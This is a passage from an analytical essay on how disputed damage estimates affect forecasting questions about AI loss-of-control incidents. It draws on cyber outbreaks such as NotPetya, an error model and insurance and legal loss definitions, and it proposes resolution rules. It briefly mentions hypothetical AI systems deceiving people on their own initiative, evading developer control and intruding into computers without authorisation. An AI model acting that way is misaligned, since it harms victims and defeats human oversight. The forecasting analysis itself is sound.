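### Why keep a severity test

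If a question sets no minimum severity, a trivial event can decide it. One trader on Manifold complained about a question on the first "real AI safety incident" because its author would judge the answer without strict criteria. The trader pointed out that a Tesla driving itself into a truck could already count.

A very low threshold has a similar problem. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* covers whether an AI system will scam someone out of at least $500 before 2030 without being explicitly instructed to. Most of the criteria concern the AI's conduct. The scam must be the AI's idea, its reasoning or behaviour must show an intent to deceive, and results from safety tests don't count. Traders gave it 60% in July 2025. By June 2026, slides titled *Where is AI in 2026 and Where is it Going* (2026) showed the Metaculus version at 99%. A Yes would show that an AI had deceived someone on its own initiative,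 but not whether such systems cause serious harm.

Researchers who study loss of control also grade it by severity. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, separates minor "deviations" from "bounded" loss of control, in which the damage is great but people can still contain it with difficulty. Deviations cause too little damage to meet the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events.

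A damage threshold also has a practical advantage, because people outside the AI companies can observe financial losses. A company that loses $300 million may have to tell its shareholders, regardless of what the AI developer publishes. To judge whether a model was out of control, a resolver needs its prompts and logs, which the developer usually holds. IST noted that the 2026 disclosures varied in detail and that it was still unclear what the test prompts had contained.

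A severity test can rely mainly on measures other than money. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) accepted several signs of disruption to critical infrastructure, including a loss above $1 million, a two-hour outage or the forced shutdown of a facility. Precautionary shutdowns alone didn't count, which would have excluded much of the Morris worm's cost. The question resolved No on 1 July 2026, with a final forecast of 4%. It covered attacks by states, but its severity test could also work for loss of control.

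The best argument against a high threshold is that it detects problems too late. A commenter on the LessWrong draft thought it would be "rather too late to learn our lesson" once an AI that deceived people to pursue its own goals had caused $1 billion of damage. Damage also depends partly on luck. IST pointed out that Hugging Face used AI to defend itself, and that a similar intrusion at a less protected organisation could easily have done more harm. The model's behaviour would have been equally worrying in both cases. A $100 million threshold is therefore a poor choice for early warning of loss of control, but a reasonable one for estimating how likely a serious accident is.

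## How a disputed figure changes the answer and the probability

The answer to a forecasting question about any of the four outbreaks could have depended on which damage figure the resolver accepted. The table shows the answers at thresholds of $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion, using the lowest and highest defensible figures. A figure counts as defensible here if a resolver could cite a published source or a simple calculation for it, even if it is probably wrong.

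Two of the high figures come from less familiar sources. Redmond Channel Partner's *Group Estimates Slammer Damage at $1 Billion* (2003) gives a range of $2.4 billion to $2.9 billion for Code Red. DNS Made Easy (2016), a competitor of Dyn, estimated the revenue lost in the Dyn attack at "a couple hundred million dollars". Its estimate attracted much less attention than the $110 million estimate from Dynatrace's chief executive.

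| Outbreak | Figure | Over $100 million? | Over $1 billion? | Over $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, low | $2 million (Stoll) | No | No | No |
| Morris worm, high | "Well over $100 million" (McAfee) | Yes | No | No |
| Code Red, low | $0.93 billion (CAIDA's count at $2,600 per machine) | Yes | No | No |
| Code Red, high | $2.9 billion (Redmond Channel Partner) | Yes | Yes | No |
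| Attack on Dyn, low | $2.7 million (Sony's loss only) | No | No | No |
| Attack on Dyn, high | About $200 million (DNS Made Easy) | Yes | No | No |
| NotPetya, low | $2.4 billion (ten companies) | Yes | Yes | No |
| NotPetya, high | "More than $10 billion" (White House, through Wired) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In eight of the twelve combinations of outbreak and threshold, the question resolves the same way under both figures. Questions about the Morris worm and the Dyn attack resolve No at $1 billion and $10 billion, and a question about Code Red resolves No at $10 billion. Questions about NotPetya resolve Yes at $100 million and $1 billion.

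Yes is also a fairly safe answer for Code Red at a threshold of $100 million, though this is less obvious. Cleaning 359,000 machines at $300 each would cost only about $108 million, and many owners never cleaned theirs. But inspecting 8 million servers, even at $12.50 each, would add another $100 million.

### The four answers that flip

McAfee calculated that the Morris worm cost $97 million, so a question with a $100 million threshold would resolve No. In the same Associated Press article, he said the real cost was probably well over $100 million, which would make the answer Yes. The resolver would have to decide whether that statement counts as a second estimate. Under Botezatu's headline figure of exactly $100 million, the question would resolve Yes if it required "at least" $100 million, but No if it required more than $100 million.

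Code Red's estimated damage is just below $1 billion at $2,600 for each machine CAIDA counted. Reaching the threshold would take about 385,000 machines, only 7% more than CAIDA saw on 19 July. InformationWeek's *Code Red: Are You Ready For The Next Attack?* reported in August that a second wave had infected more than 250,000 servers. If about a tenth of these were new victims, the total would pass $1 billion, and if all were new, it would be about $1.6 billion. A resolver could also treat the two waves as separate incidents, and then neither would reach $1 billion at that cost per machine.

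Damage from the Dyn attack exceeds $100 million only if the $110 million figure or DNS Made Easy's estimate is correct. DNS Made Easy says it extrapolated from the affected domains and past outages, but it does not show the calculation. In its press release, the company claims that dozens of top sites each lost tens of millions of dollars in three hours. It cites a 20-minute outage that cost Amazon about $3.75 million, equivalent to $34 million over three hours. Few of Dyn's customers could have lost money as fast as Amazon did.

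The press release also cites a range of $82,200 to $256,000 for a single outage at one business. Multiplying this by the 500 or so companies that relied entirely on Dyn gives $41 million to $128 million. That range includes the $100 million threshold, so even this rough check doesn't settle the answer.

Wired put NotPetya's damage at "more than $10 billion", in a sentence that Xanni (2018) quoted in an online post. Most later accounts drop "more than". For example, *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, gives "an estimated $10 billion" without naming a source. A question that requires damage above $10 billion would therefore resolve Yes under Wired's wording and No under the blog's.

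Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva wrote the blog post, but their own research doesn't clearly support either answer. The final version of their study put the losses of eight companies and their customers at $9.1 billion, but according to Roland, the first draft put the customers' losses alone at $15 billion. A resolver relying on this research would have answered Yes in 2020, based on the draft, and No in 2021, based on the final version.

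The answer can also depend on when the question closes. Three weeks after NotPetya, Barlyn (2017) reported Cyence's estimate of $850 million. A question with a $1 billion threshold closing in July 2017 would probably have resolved No, even though Yes later became one of the most certain answers in the table.

### How often published ranges cross a threshold

Disputes like those over the four outbreaks are common. In Johansmeyer's dataset of 24 large cyber events, 14 have conflicting estimates. Published estimates fall on both sides of $1 billion for five of them (Chernobyl, Melissa, Nimda, SirCam and SQL Slammer) and on both sides of $10 billion for another six (the Love Bug, Klez, Swen, MyDoom, NotPetya and MOVEit). For 11 of the 14 events, a resolver could therefore have justified either answer to a question that used one of these two thresholds.

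A disputed figure can change the answer even when the estimates are close together. The seven estimates for SQL Slammer, a worm from 2003, run from $750 million to $1.2 billion, so whether the damage passed a $1 billion threshold depends on which estimate is used. The estimates for the SoBig worm span $7 billion, but all of those in the dataset are far above $10 billion and would give the same answer at that threshold.

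Estimates also commonly equal the threshold exactly, because people like round numbers for both. Johansmeyer chose exactly $1 billion for five events and exactly $10 billion for two. For these seven events, a question's answer could depend on whether its criteria said "at least" or "more than".

### A simple model of the error

A simple model can show how errors in damage estimates affect the probability of a Yes. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its inputs for AI incidents. It assumes that

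reported figure = true loss × random error

where an error of 3 means that the figure is three times too high, and an error of 1/3 means that it is three times too low. If the logarithm of the error follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, the probability that the reported figure exceeds the threshold is

P(yes) = Φ((ln L + b − ln T) / σ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- L is the true loss and T is the damage threshold.
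- ln is the natural logarithm. It turns multiplication into addition, so figures three times too high and three times too low are equally far from the truth.
- b is the bias, or the average error on the logarithmic scale. It is 0 if estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low, and ln 3, or about 1.1, if they are typically three times too high.
- σ is the spread, or the standard deviation of the errors on the same scale.
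- Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that is below a given point. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(−1) is about 16%.

Suppose an incident truly costs $400 million, the threshold is $1 billion, and estimates are unbiased with σ = 1.15. About two-thirds of estimates will be within a factor of 3.2 of the truth. On the logarithmic scale, the true loss is 0.92 below the threshold, or 0.80 standard deviations, and Φ(−0.80) is about 21%. The correct answer is No, so a resolver who relies on a single estimate has a 21% chance of getting it wrong.

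A value of 1.15 is not extreme. It implies that half of all pairs of independent estimates would differ by more than a factor of three. For the CrowdStrike outage, Parametrix's estimate was 3.2 times Cyence's best estimate, and the highest estimate for MyDoom in Johansmeyer's dataset is almost ten times the lowest.

Bias matters even more. If estimates are typically three times the true damage, the probability of a Yes rises from 21% to about 56%. A bias that large is plausible because Computer Economics' $2.6 billion for Code Red is 2.8 times the figure recalculated from CAIDA's count. A resolver who adds up only the losses that companies disclose might instead get a third of the true damage, which would reduce the probability to 4%.

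### Accepting any one of several estimates

Rules that accept many kinds of evidence can make a wrong Yes much more likely. Manifold's question on loss of control accepts several kinds of source and has no rule for when they disagree, so a resolver might answer Yes if any credible source gives a figure above the threshold.

Suppose five unbiased, independent estimates are made of the $400 million loss, and each has a 79% chance of being below $1 billion. The chance that all five are below $1 billion is 0.79⁵, or about 30%, so a question that needs only one estimate above $1 billion has about a 70% chance of resolving Yes. If the question needed all five to be above $1 billion, the chance of a Yes would be only about 0.04%, even though the incident and the estimates are the same.

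The 70% probability depends on the estimates being independent, and published damage estimates often aren't. The table shows how the probability falls when the estimates share sources.

| Relationship between the five estimates | Chance that at least one exceeds $1 billion |
|---|---|
| All independent | 70% |
| Each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5 | 51% |
| All copied from two independent estimates | 38% |
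| All copied from one estimate | 21% |

The nine published figures for Code Red probably come from one or two firms, so counting them as nine chances for an overestimate would be a mistake. Copying also makes errors harder to notice. A resolver who sees the same figure in five articles will probably feel more confident than one who sees it in only one, even though the chance of a wrong answer is still 21%.

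A shared bias has the opposite effect. If all five estimates have independent random errors but are typically three times too high, the chance that at least one exceeds $1 billion is about 98%.

### What forecasters learn to predict

To score well, a forecaster has to predict how the question will resolve, which depends partly on which damage figures people publish and how the resolver treats them. Knowing whether security firms will announce a total in time may be more useful than knowing how much damage an AI system is likely to cause.

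The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose estimates are three times too high, so the chance of a Yes is 56%. A forecaster who correctly expects a loss of about $400 million, and so gives a 5% chance that damage will exceed $1 billion, will average about 0.51. Someone who knows nothing about the damage but always answers 50% will do better, with a score of 0.25.

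Forecasters can read the criteria before they answer, and an experienced one would learn to say 56%. This would improve the score, but it would mislead anyone who reads the forecast as the chance of a billion-dollar disaster, which is zero in this example.

Unbiased errors can also make disasters seem more common, because there are usually more small incidents than large ones. Suppose there are four incidents costing $400 million for every one costing $2.5 billion, and each incident gets a single unbiased estimate. The estimate for the large incident has a 79% chance of passing $1 billion. The estimate for each small one has a 21% chance, so on average 0.85 of the four will pass. There would then be about 1.6 Yes answers for every true billion-dollar incident, and slightly more than half of them would be wrong. A forecaster who used past resolutions to estimate how often such disasters happen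 would get about 1.6 times the true rate.

### People with an interest in the figure

Anyone can publish a damage estimate, including people who benefit from a high one. DNS Made Easy's press release advised companies to buy a second DNS service, which DNS Made Easy sells. Its estimate may have been honest, but a resolver searching for the cost of the Dyn attack would find a precise-sounding claim of expert analysis from a company with something to gain.

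If the resolver needs only one figure above the threshold, an additional estimate can greatly raise the chance of a Yes. With five unbiased, independent estimates, that chance is 70%. Adding a sixth from a vendor whose figures are typically three times too high raises it to 87%. A low estimate from the AI developer responsible for the incident would not lower it, because low figures have no effect under this rule. If the resolver instead waited for the developer's figure, the developer could influence the answer by publishing a low figure or none at all.

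People betting on a question have an interest in the figure too. The Manifold question uses play money, so anyone is unlikely to commission a study to win it. If large sums of real money were at stake, someone might promote a favourable estimate to journalists. Vendors already promote estimates to journalists for commercial reasons, so a question can resolve wrongly even if no one is trying to manipulate it.

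### Two platforms with different answers

Two platforms could ask the same question about the same incident and resolve it differently, even if they agree about its cause. In the model, if each resolver relies on a different unbiased estimate of the $400 million loss, there is a 34% chance that they will give different answers for a $1 billion threshold. If both use the same estimate, they will always agree, but they could both be wrong.

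Conflicting estimates can also come from the same firm. Johansmeyer's dataset gives Cyence's estimate for the WannaCry attack as $4 billion, from a May 2017 news article. By July, Barlyn was reporting Cyence's figure as $8 billion. With a $5 billion threshold, two resolvers who trusted Cyence could have given opposite answers because they had read different articles.

This would matter to anyone comparing the platforms' forecasts or records. A gap between their probabilities might reflect different expectations about how each platform's resolver will decide rather than different beliefs about AI.

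### When the threshold is far from the loss

One could reasonably object that most questions don't end up so close to their thresholds. If the true loss is far from the threshold, even large errors won't change the answer. The table applies the model to the same $400 million loss at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Correct answer | P(yes), one unbiased estimate | P(yes), one estimate typically three times too high | P(yes), any of five unbiased, independent estimates |
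|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Yes | 89% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| $1 billion | No | 21% | 56% | 70% |
| $10 billion | No | 0.3% | 3% | 1.3% |

With unbiased estimates and σ = 1.15, a single estimate gives the right answer at least 95% of the time if the true loss differs from the threshold by a factor of about 6.6 or more. If estimates are typically three times too high, a single estimate gives a correct No that often only if the threshold is at least about 20 times the true loss.

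Errors in damage estimates are unlikely to change the answer for many of the AI incidents that have happened so far. If an AI agent's break-in truly cost $1 million, an unbiased estimate would have about a 0.003% chance of exceeding $100 million. If estimates were typically ten times too high, the chance would still be only about 2%. If every incident in a year were this small, the question would almost certainly resolve No, even with poor estimates.

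The reply defends a particular threshold less well, because when the question opens, nobody knows how large the loss will be. A $1 billion threshold works well if the worst incident costs $20 million or $20 billion, but badly if it costs $700 million. The probability of a wrong resolution therefore depends on how likely the worst incident is to come close to the threshold. For rare, very costly accidents, the risk of a wrong resolution is probably a small part of the total uncertainty, but if the probability of a Yes is only a few per cent, that risk could account for a large part of it.

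The model also understates the chance of extreme errors. With σ = 1.15, fewer than one in 30,000 unbiased estimates would be 100 times too high, but published figures include misprints and claims that nobody seems to have checked. In October 2025, a DNS fault at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) disrupted many businesses. *AWS down* (2025), an interview on the University of Colorado Boulder's website, mentions that some unnamed experts put the economic impact at "hundreds of billions of dollars".

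That would be at least $200 billion, which is more than half of what the whole world produces in a day and 20 times the White House's figure for NotPetya. That figure is very hard to believe for an outage that left most of the economy running. But a resolver who accepted it would have to answer Yes at a threshold of $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion, so even a threshold many times higher than the true loss can't fully prevent a wrong Yes if the resolver accepts any published figure.

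## Ways to write a loss threshold that can be resolved

Insurers, courts and regulators also have to act on disputed losses. Some decide in advance who will measure the loss, some decide which costs count, and a few do both. Most AI forecasting questions with damage thresholds don't specify either one.

### Insurance contracts that pay on an index

An insurer that fears a bad hurricane season can buy an industry loss warranty, a contract that pays when the whole industry's loss from one event exceeds an agreed sum. For American events, the parties usually rely on loss estimates from Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of the data firm Verisk. A contract might pay $10 million if PCS estimates the insured loss from a single storm at more than $20 billion.

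PCS tracks an event if it expects at least $25 million of insured property losses, spread over a significant number of insurers and policyholders. It surveys insurers in confidence, estimates the losses of those that don't reply, and publishes a total. For large events it repeats the survey roughly every two months until the total settles. To allow for these revisions, the contracts set a final date, often two or three years after the event, and use the latest estimate as of that date.

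The buyer and seller don't have to believe the estimate is exact, as long as they agree beforehand to use it. Insurers use the term "basis risk" for the chance that the index will differ from the buyer's own loss. A question writer who relies on a published total takes a similar risk, because the total may differ from the true damage.

PCS counts only insured loss, which is its main limitation for a question writer. Estimates of the insured share of cyber losses range from about 10% to 70%, so $100 million of total damage could mean $10 million to $70 million of insured loss. PCS would count little of the damage from an AI system that mostly harmed uninsured hospitals and public agencies. PCS also sells its estimates to subscribers, so many forecasters couldn't see the figure that decided their question.

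Johansmeyer (2024), in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*, complained that the cyber sector "lacks a reliable scorekeeper". He used to run PCS and developed its first tools for cyber risk. For natural disasters, the reinsurers Munich Re and Swiss Re keep databases of insured and total economic losses that go back half a century.

### The Cyber Monitoring Centre

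Since February 2025, the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that began as a project of the insurer CFC and the law firm Weightmans, has graded cyber events from 1 to 5 by their cost and reach. It considers events that cost more than £100 million, affect several organisations and leave enough data to assess, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s Cyber Monitoring Centre begins incident classification work*. SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre* puts the start of Category 5 at £5 billion.

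The Cyber Monitoring Centre combines polls of businesses, technical data, models based on earlier incidents, and interviews with victims, lawyers and claims handlers. Hayes's *Will the new Cyber Monitoring Centre’s categorisation scale really help?* lists business interruption, data restoration, incident response, ransoms, transferred funds and downstream loss among the losses the Centre counts. An economist would leave out the ransoms and transferred funds, so a question writer who names the Centre as a source also accepts its definition of damage.

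The table shows its two rulings on events in 2025. The dollar conversions come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Sets Its Sights on US Expansion*.

| Event | Category | Estimate | Range | Range in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op | 2 | £355 million | £270 million to £440 million | $360 million to $587 million |
| Attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) | 3 | £1.9 billion | £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion | $2.1 billion to $2.8 billion |

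Neither range crosses $100 million or $1 billion, so a question with either threshold would have had a clear answer.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) published enough of its JLR calculation for outsiders to test it. JLR's British plants stopped for about five weeks, and each week cost the company £108 million in lost profit and fixed costs. The Centre assumed that production then recovered in a straight line from 8 October to early January, about 13 weeks at an average of half output, which is equivalent to another six and a half weeks of full stoppage. The stoppage and recovery together cost JLR roughly £1.2 billion. The Centre also assumed that JLR would run at 120% of normal output for three months afterwards, which partly allows for cars that were only delayed. Most of the remaining cost fell on suppliers and dealers.

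The estimated total depends heavily on the date of full recovery. A return to full production four weeks later than assumed would add about £216 million at JLR alone, enough to push the total just past the top of the range. But JLR later told investors that production was back to normal by mid-November, earlier than assumed. On the same straight-line assumption, that would cut JLR's loss by about £400 million and the total to about £1.5 billion, below the bottom of the range. The event would still be in Category 3, which covers losses of £1 billion to £5 billion and requires a material effect on more than 2,700 organisations, so a wide category can still be correct when the estimated total is wrong.

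A ruling also takes a lot of work. Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US* reports that four to six people worked full time on JLR for over a month, without any comment from the company. A committee of five experts then tested their findings in a half-day workshop. Volunteer resolvers won't do this much work themselves, but they can cite the Centre's ruling, as anyone can. The Centre aims to rule within 30 days, though both rulings came about eight weeks after the attacks became public.

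The Centre also had to decide what counts as a single event. Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event* gives the Centre's three reasons for combining the attacks on the two retailers: the same attacker was probably responsible, the attacks happened close together, and the methods were similar. The Centre left out an attack on Harrods because too little was known about the cause and impact. A question about AI could use a similar test to decide whether one faulty model that harms 23 companies has caused one incident or 23.

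For a worldwide question, the Centre's biggest weakness is that it counts only UK losses. Its estimate for JLR excluded the company's overseas plants and foreign suppliers. An American counterpart should open in 2027. The Centre's minimum of £100 million, or about $130 million, is slightly too high for a $100 million question, because an event costing $110 million would get no ruling. The Centre's July 2026 study of cloud outages modelled hypothetical events and didn't grade a real one.

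Loss estimates can still conflict when a question names a respected body as its source. According to Insurance Day's *Cyber Monitoring Centre launches categorisation system*, the Centre would have put the 2024 CrowdStrike outage in Category 3. If that category implies a British loss of at least £1 billion, as it did for JLR, Britain alone would account for more than three-quarters of Cyence's best estimate of $1.7 billion, and it is unlikely that both estimates are right.

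Insurers can already write the Centre's categories into their policies. Insurance Business' *Behind the scenes of a world-first launch* gives the example of cover for systemic events "up to Category Two". Leiserson (2025), in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, wants governments to use such grades to release emergency aid. The United States created a Cyber Response and Recovery Fund in 2021 but has never spent any of it. Leiserson attributes this partly to criteria that are hard to assess, such as whether "otherwise available resources" could deal with the incident. He also notes that the Centre still has to validate its first estimates against later data.

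### Legal definitions of loss

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act had a $1,000 threshold when prosecutors used it against Morris. It now has a $5,000 threshold for many cases and defines loss as "any reasonable cost to any victim", including the cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage, and restoring data and systems to their earlier condition. Lost revenue and other consequential damages count if an interruption of service caused them.

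This wording settles several of the disputes about the Morris worm. Most of the Army laboratory's 500 hours would count as response and assessment. Work that left its systems more secure than before would not count, because restoration only includes returning a system to its earlier condition. The Cyber Monitoring Centre applied the same limit to JLR's computer systems. A fall in share price doesn't fit the definition easily. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the definition as focusing on technological harms, such as corrupted files.

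It is less clear whether "any victim" includes the customers of a hacked company, and people can argue about what is reasonable. The Act doesn't name anyone to calculate the total, so a prosecutor or plaintiff has to prove it in court, where the other side can challenge it. This tests the total better than most published estimates are tested, but it is slow. Morris's appeal ended more than two years after the worm.

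Newer laws on AI use much larger sums. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The incident must involve one of several kinds of conduct, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. The law excludes falls in the value of shares, and whether to count them is one of the worst ambiguities in the Manifold question.

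But lost business income may not count as a loss of property. NotPetya cost the food company Mondelez $180 million, of which $84 million went on investigation and restoration. If the same share applied to all ten companies with reported losses, investigation and restoration would account for about $1.1 billion of their $2.4 billion total. A lawyer who excluded lost income could therefore argue that NotPetya barely passed California's threshold.

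New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought its definition close to California's. The version that legislators passed in 2025 instead counted "damages to rights in money or property", which more clearly covers stolen funds.

Neither law names anyone to measure the loss. They mostly don't need to, because a developer planning for a catastrophe only has to judge whether a billion-dollar loss is foreseeable. But California also requires developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, generally within 15 days of discovering it. Someone would presumably have to judge by then whether the harm had passed $1 billion, and after NotPetya even Cyence's early estimate of $850 million took three weeks.

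The European Union has a more practical definition for banks and other financial firms. Rules issued in 2024 under its Digital Operational Resilience Act list eight kinds of cost, including stolen funds, replacement equipment, extra staff costs, compensation to customers and lost revenue. They exclude routine maintenance and later improvements. The firm estimates these costs itself and reports to its supervisor, and a total above €100,000 counts toward classifying the incident as major. A question writer could borrow most of this list, though counting lost revenue in full overstates lost profit.

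### Designing the question

A closed list of losses, like the one in the EU rules, works better than the word "damage" with a few examples. Some published figures combine listed losses with unlisted ones, so the criteria also need a rule for mixed figures. The safest rule is to exclude them unless the source gives a breakdown.

A question that relies on a named source needs a fallback, because the source may never assess the incident. The criteria should also specify how to interpret a missing assessment. If the Cyber Monitoring Centre doesn't grade an event, the loss may have been small, or it may have been impossible to assess, as with Harrods.

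When several estimates exist, the rule for choosing among them can matter more than their quality. The table uses the error model described earlier, with a $1 billion threshold and five unbiased, independent estimates.

| Rule for a Yes | Wrong Yes if the true loss is $400 million | Wrong No if the true loss is $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Any estimate exceeds the threshold | 70% | 0.04% |
| The median exceeds it | 7% | 7% |
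| Even the lowest exceeds it | 0.04% | 70% |

The median estimate is the best general choice. The lowest estimate makes sense only if a wrong Yes would be much worse than a wrong No. If all the estimates are copies of one another, the median doesn't help, and the chance of error is still 21%. Using the median also makes the effect of a shared bias slightly worse. If all five estimates are typically three times too high, the chance of a wrong Yes is about 62%, compared with 56% for a single estimate. The criteria should therefore count estimates from the same source only once and exclude those from vendors with something to sell.

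A waiting period gives victims time to publish their accounts. Without one, an incident in December is very hard to resolve. Under Manifold's question about serious damage to a major company, traders need only show that a claim is more likely true than not (a preponderance of the evidence), but they must post all the evidence in the comments before the question closes on 31 December. A year's wait would allow time for most annual reports to be published. A longer wait would also allow time for insurance claims and academic studies, but forecasters would get their scores long after they had stopped thinking about the question.

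The price year matters less, but it is easy to get wrong. In 2024, Johansmeyer included events that cost at least $800 million in 2023 prices. His later dataset uses $800 million in 2025 prices. At his inflation rate of 3%, the old threshold equals $849 million in 2025 prices, so an event costing $820 million in 2025 prices qualifies for the later dataset but not the earlier one. A question that covers a single year is simplest without an inflation adjustment.

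A writer can also ask the same question at several thresholds, such as $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion. A disputed figure will then usually change only one of the answers, and the forecasts together show how large a loss people expect, but each question attracts fewer forecasters.

A panel of judges can settle the answer if the published figures don't. In the error model, three judges with independent and unbiased estimates would reach the wrong majority verdict on the $400 million loss about 12% of the time, compared with 21% for one judge. This improvement depends on the judges working separately. The five experts on the Cyber Monitoring Centre's committee tested a single team's model. Their review probably caught some mistakes, but it didn't produce five independent estimates. Judges also need a reason to do the work, and few people would spend weeks on a question that awards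 only points.

### Measures other than money

A count of interrupted organisations is often available sooner than a cost estimate. Within weeks of the attack on Dyn, BitSight reported that about 3,500 companies had used Dyn's service, but nobody has established how much those companies lost. Using a count also avoids arguments about wages and delayed sales.

Counts of affected organisations, however, treat a brief inconvenience and a ruined business alike. JLR lost roughly £800 million even if production was back to normal by mid-November, while a dealership that couldn't register cars for a few days might also be one of the 5,000 organisations affected. The Centre tries to address this by counting only organisations with a material financial impact, but then someone has to estimate losses again. The unit the Centre counts is also easy to get wrong. Leiserson and Infosecurity Magazine both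 describe the second part of its scale as a count of people, but its JLR ruling counts organisations.

Days of outage are fairly easy to observe from outside, at least for a public website, but their cost varies widely. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* models how a failure in one industry reduces the output of others. It estimates that a telecommunications failure lasting about a week would cost the United States $1.5 billion. An attack on hospitals lasting two to three weeks would cost between $6.2 billion and $62.1 billion, depending mostly on how quickly they recover. Per week of outage, the hospital attack could cost anywhere from slightly more than the telecommunications failure to about 20 times as much.

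Recovery is also hard to date. JLR restarted limited production on 8 October but took weeks to reach its normal output. A question about the length of the outage would have to specify which date ends it.

Official severity grades might seem to avoid both problems. *Categorising UK cyber incidents*, an article by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the centre grades incidents by their severity and potential impact on the country, and uses the grades to decide how to respond. Such a grade is a judgement about what an incident might do, not what it did. This could be an advantage for a question about loss of control, since a near miss would still count.

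Statistics from New Zealand show why an agency might prefer grades to money. *Quarter three cyber security insights 2025*, from the country's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, lists 1,249 incidents, but only 362 reports gave the amount of a loss. A resolver adding up losses would have had no figure for about 70% of the incidents. The agency still graded most of the incidents, placing five in the third-highest category and none above it.

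These measures are probably most useful for deciding when to examine an incident more closely. An outbreak that reaches 100,000 computers would cost $100 million if the average cost were $1,000 per computer, so it is worth asking judges for an estimate even if no victim has published one.

### The $100 million question, rewritten

The version below keeps the Manifold question's subject, year and threshold, and replaces its list of acceptable evidence with an order of steps.

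**Will an AI loss-of-control incident that begins in 2026 cause more than $100 million of direct loss?**

1. **Incident.** An AI system enters, alters, disables or takes something from computers or accounts without authorisation from anyone responsible for the system. Poor supervision doesn't disqualify an incident, but a person's decision to use the system for harm does. Harm to several victims is one incident if the same model caused it by similar means within 30 days.
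2. **Victims.** Only losses to people and organisations whose own computers or accounts the system reached count. Losses to their customers and suppliers don't.
3. **Losses.** Four kinds count: investigating and containing the incident; restoring systems and data to their earlier condition; lost profit and uncovered fixed costs while systems were down, minus whatever the victim made up later; and money or other assets that the system took and the victim hasn't recovered. Nothing else counts, including lost revenue as such, falls in share price, fines, court awards and security upgrades. Insurance payments don't reduce a loss.
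4. **Money.** Amounts are in US dollars of the year when the victim bore the cost, with no adjustment for inflation. Other currencies convert at the average rate for the month when the incident began.
5. **Deadline.** The resolver waits until 31 December 2027 and uses the latest figure that each source has published by then.
6. **Victims' figures.** The resolver first adds up the losses that victims state in financial reports, regulatory filings or sworn court documents, taking the low end of any range and leaving out any figure that mixes losses under rule 3 with others. If the sum exceeds $100 million, the answer is Yes.
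7. **Independent totals.** Otherwise, the resolver takes the median of all totals for these losses from organisations that publish their methods and don't sell security products. Totals that share a source count once, and with an even number the lower of the two middle totals decides. More than $100 million means Yes, and any other result means No.
8. **Judges.** If no total qualifies, the answer is No unless the sum under rule 6 reaches $20 million, or a published count shows at least 1,000 victims or 100,000 affected computers. In those cases, three judges, whom the author names before the question opens, each estimate the loss without consulting the others, and the middle estimate decides. Judges can't bet on the question or have a financial interest in the AI's developer or a victim.

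### NotPetya under the new rules

This example applies the rules to NotPetya, treating the malware as the AI system and moving every date back nine years, so the deadline is 31 December 2018.

Rule 6 excludes most of the famous figures. Merck's $670 million combined lost sales with manufacturing and repair costs, and Maersk's $300 million included lost revenue. The published tallies don't clearly break down FedEx's $400 million. The two usable figures are the $84 million Mondelez spent on investigation and restoration and the $76 million in operating income Saint-Gobain lost in the first half of 2017, which is roughly lost profit plus uncovered fixed costs. Both come from the companies' 2017 results, so they meet the deadline.

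The losses add up to $160 million, so the question resolves Yes. The sum would have fallen to $100 million only if Saint-Gobain had later made up almost four-fifths of its lost income. The resolver doesn't need to consider the White House's $10 billion estimate, Merck's insurance claims or the models of downstream loss.

A question with a $1 billion threshold and otherwise identical rules would be much harder to resolve. Counting the Merck, FedEx and Maersk figures in full would bring the sum to about $1.5 billion. If only 29% of those figures was lost income, as with Saint-Gobain's lost sales, the sum would be about $560 million. Rule 6 leaves the three figures out, and the White House assessment doesn't qualify under rule 7 because nobody has published its method. The answer would therefore depend on the three judges, who would need breakdowns that the companies may never have released.

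### What the rewrite costs

The new question is about 400 words long, and a forecaster has to read all of it to know what they are predicting. Adding up victims' figures could take a resolver a day, far more than the 15 minutes that Metaculus recommends. Two careful readers could also interpret any of the additional rules differently. The rules don't make the AI condition easier to judge, since the developer will usually still hold the logs.

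The rewrite also misses some damaging incidents. Code Red would go to the judges, because CAIDA counted 359,000 infected computers, but the cost of inspecting 8 million other servers wouldn't count. The clean-up alone may have cost less than $100 million, so the judges could easily answer No, although the worm's total cost was almost certainly higher. The sum under rule 6 would also omit losses at private companies that publish nothing, so an incident that hit only a few of them could resolve No without reaching the judges.

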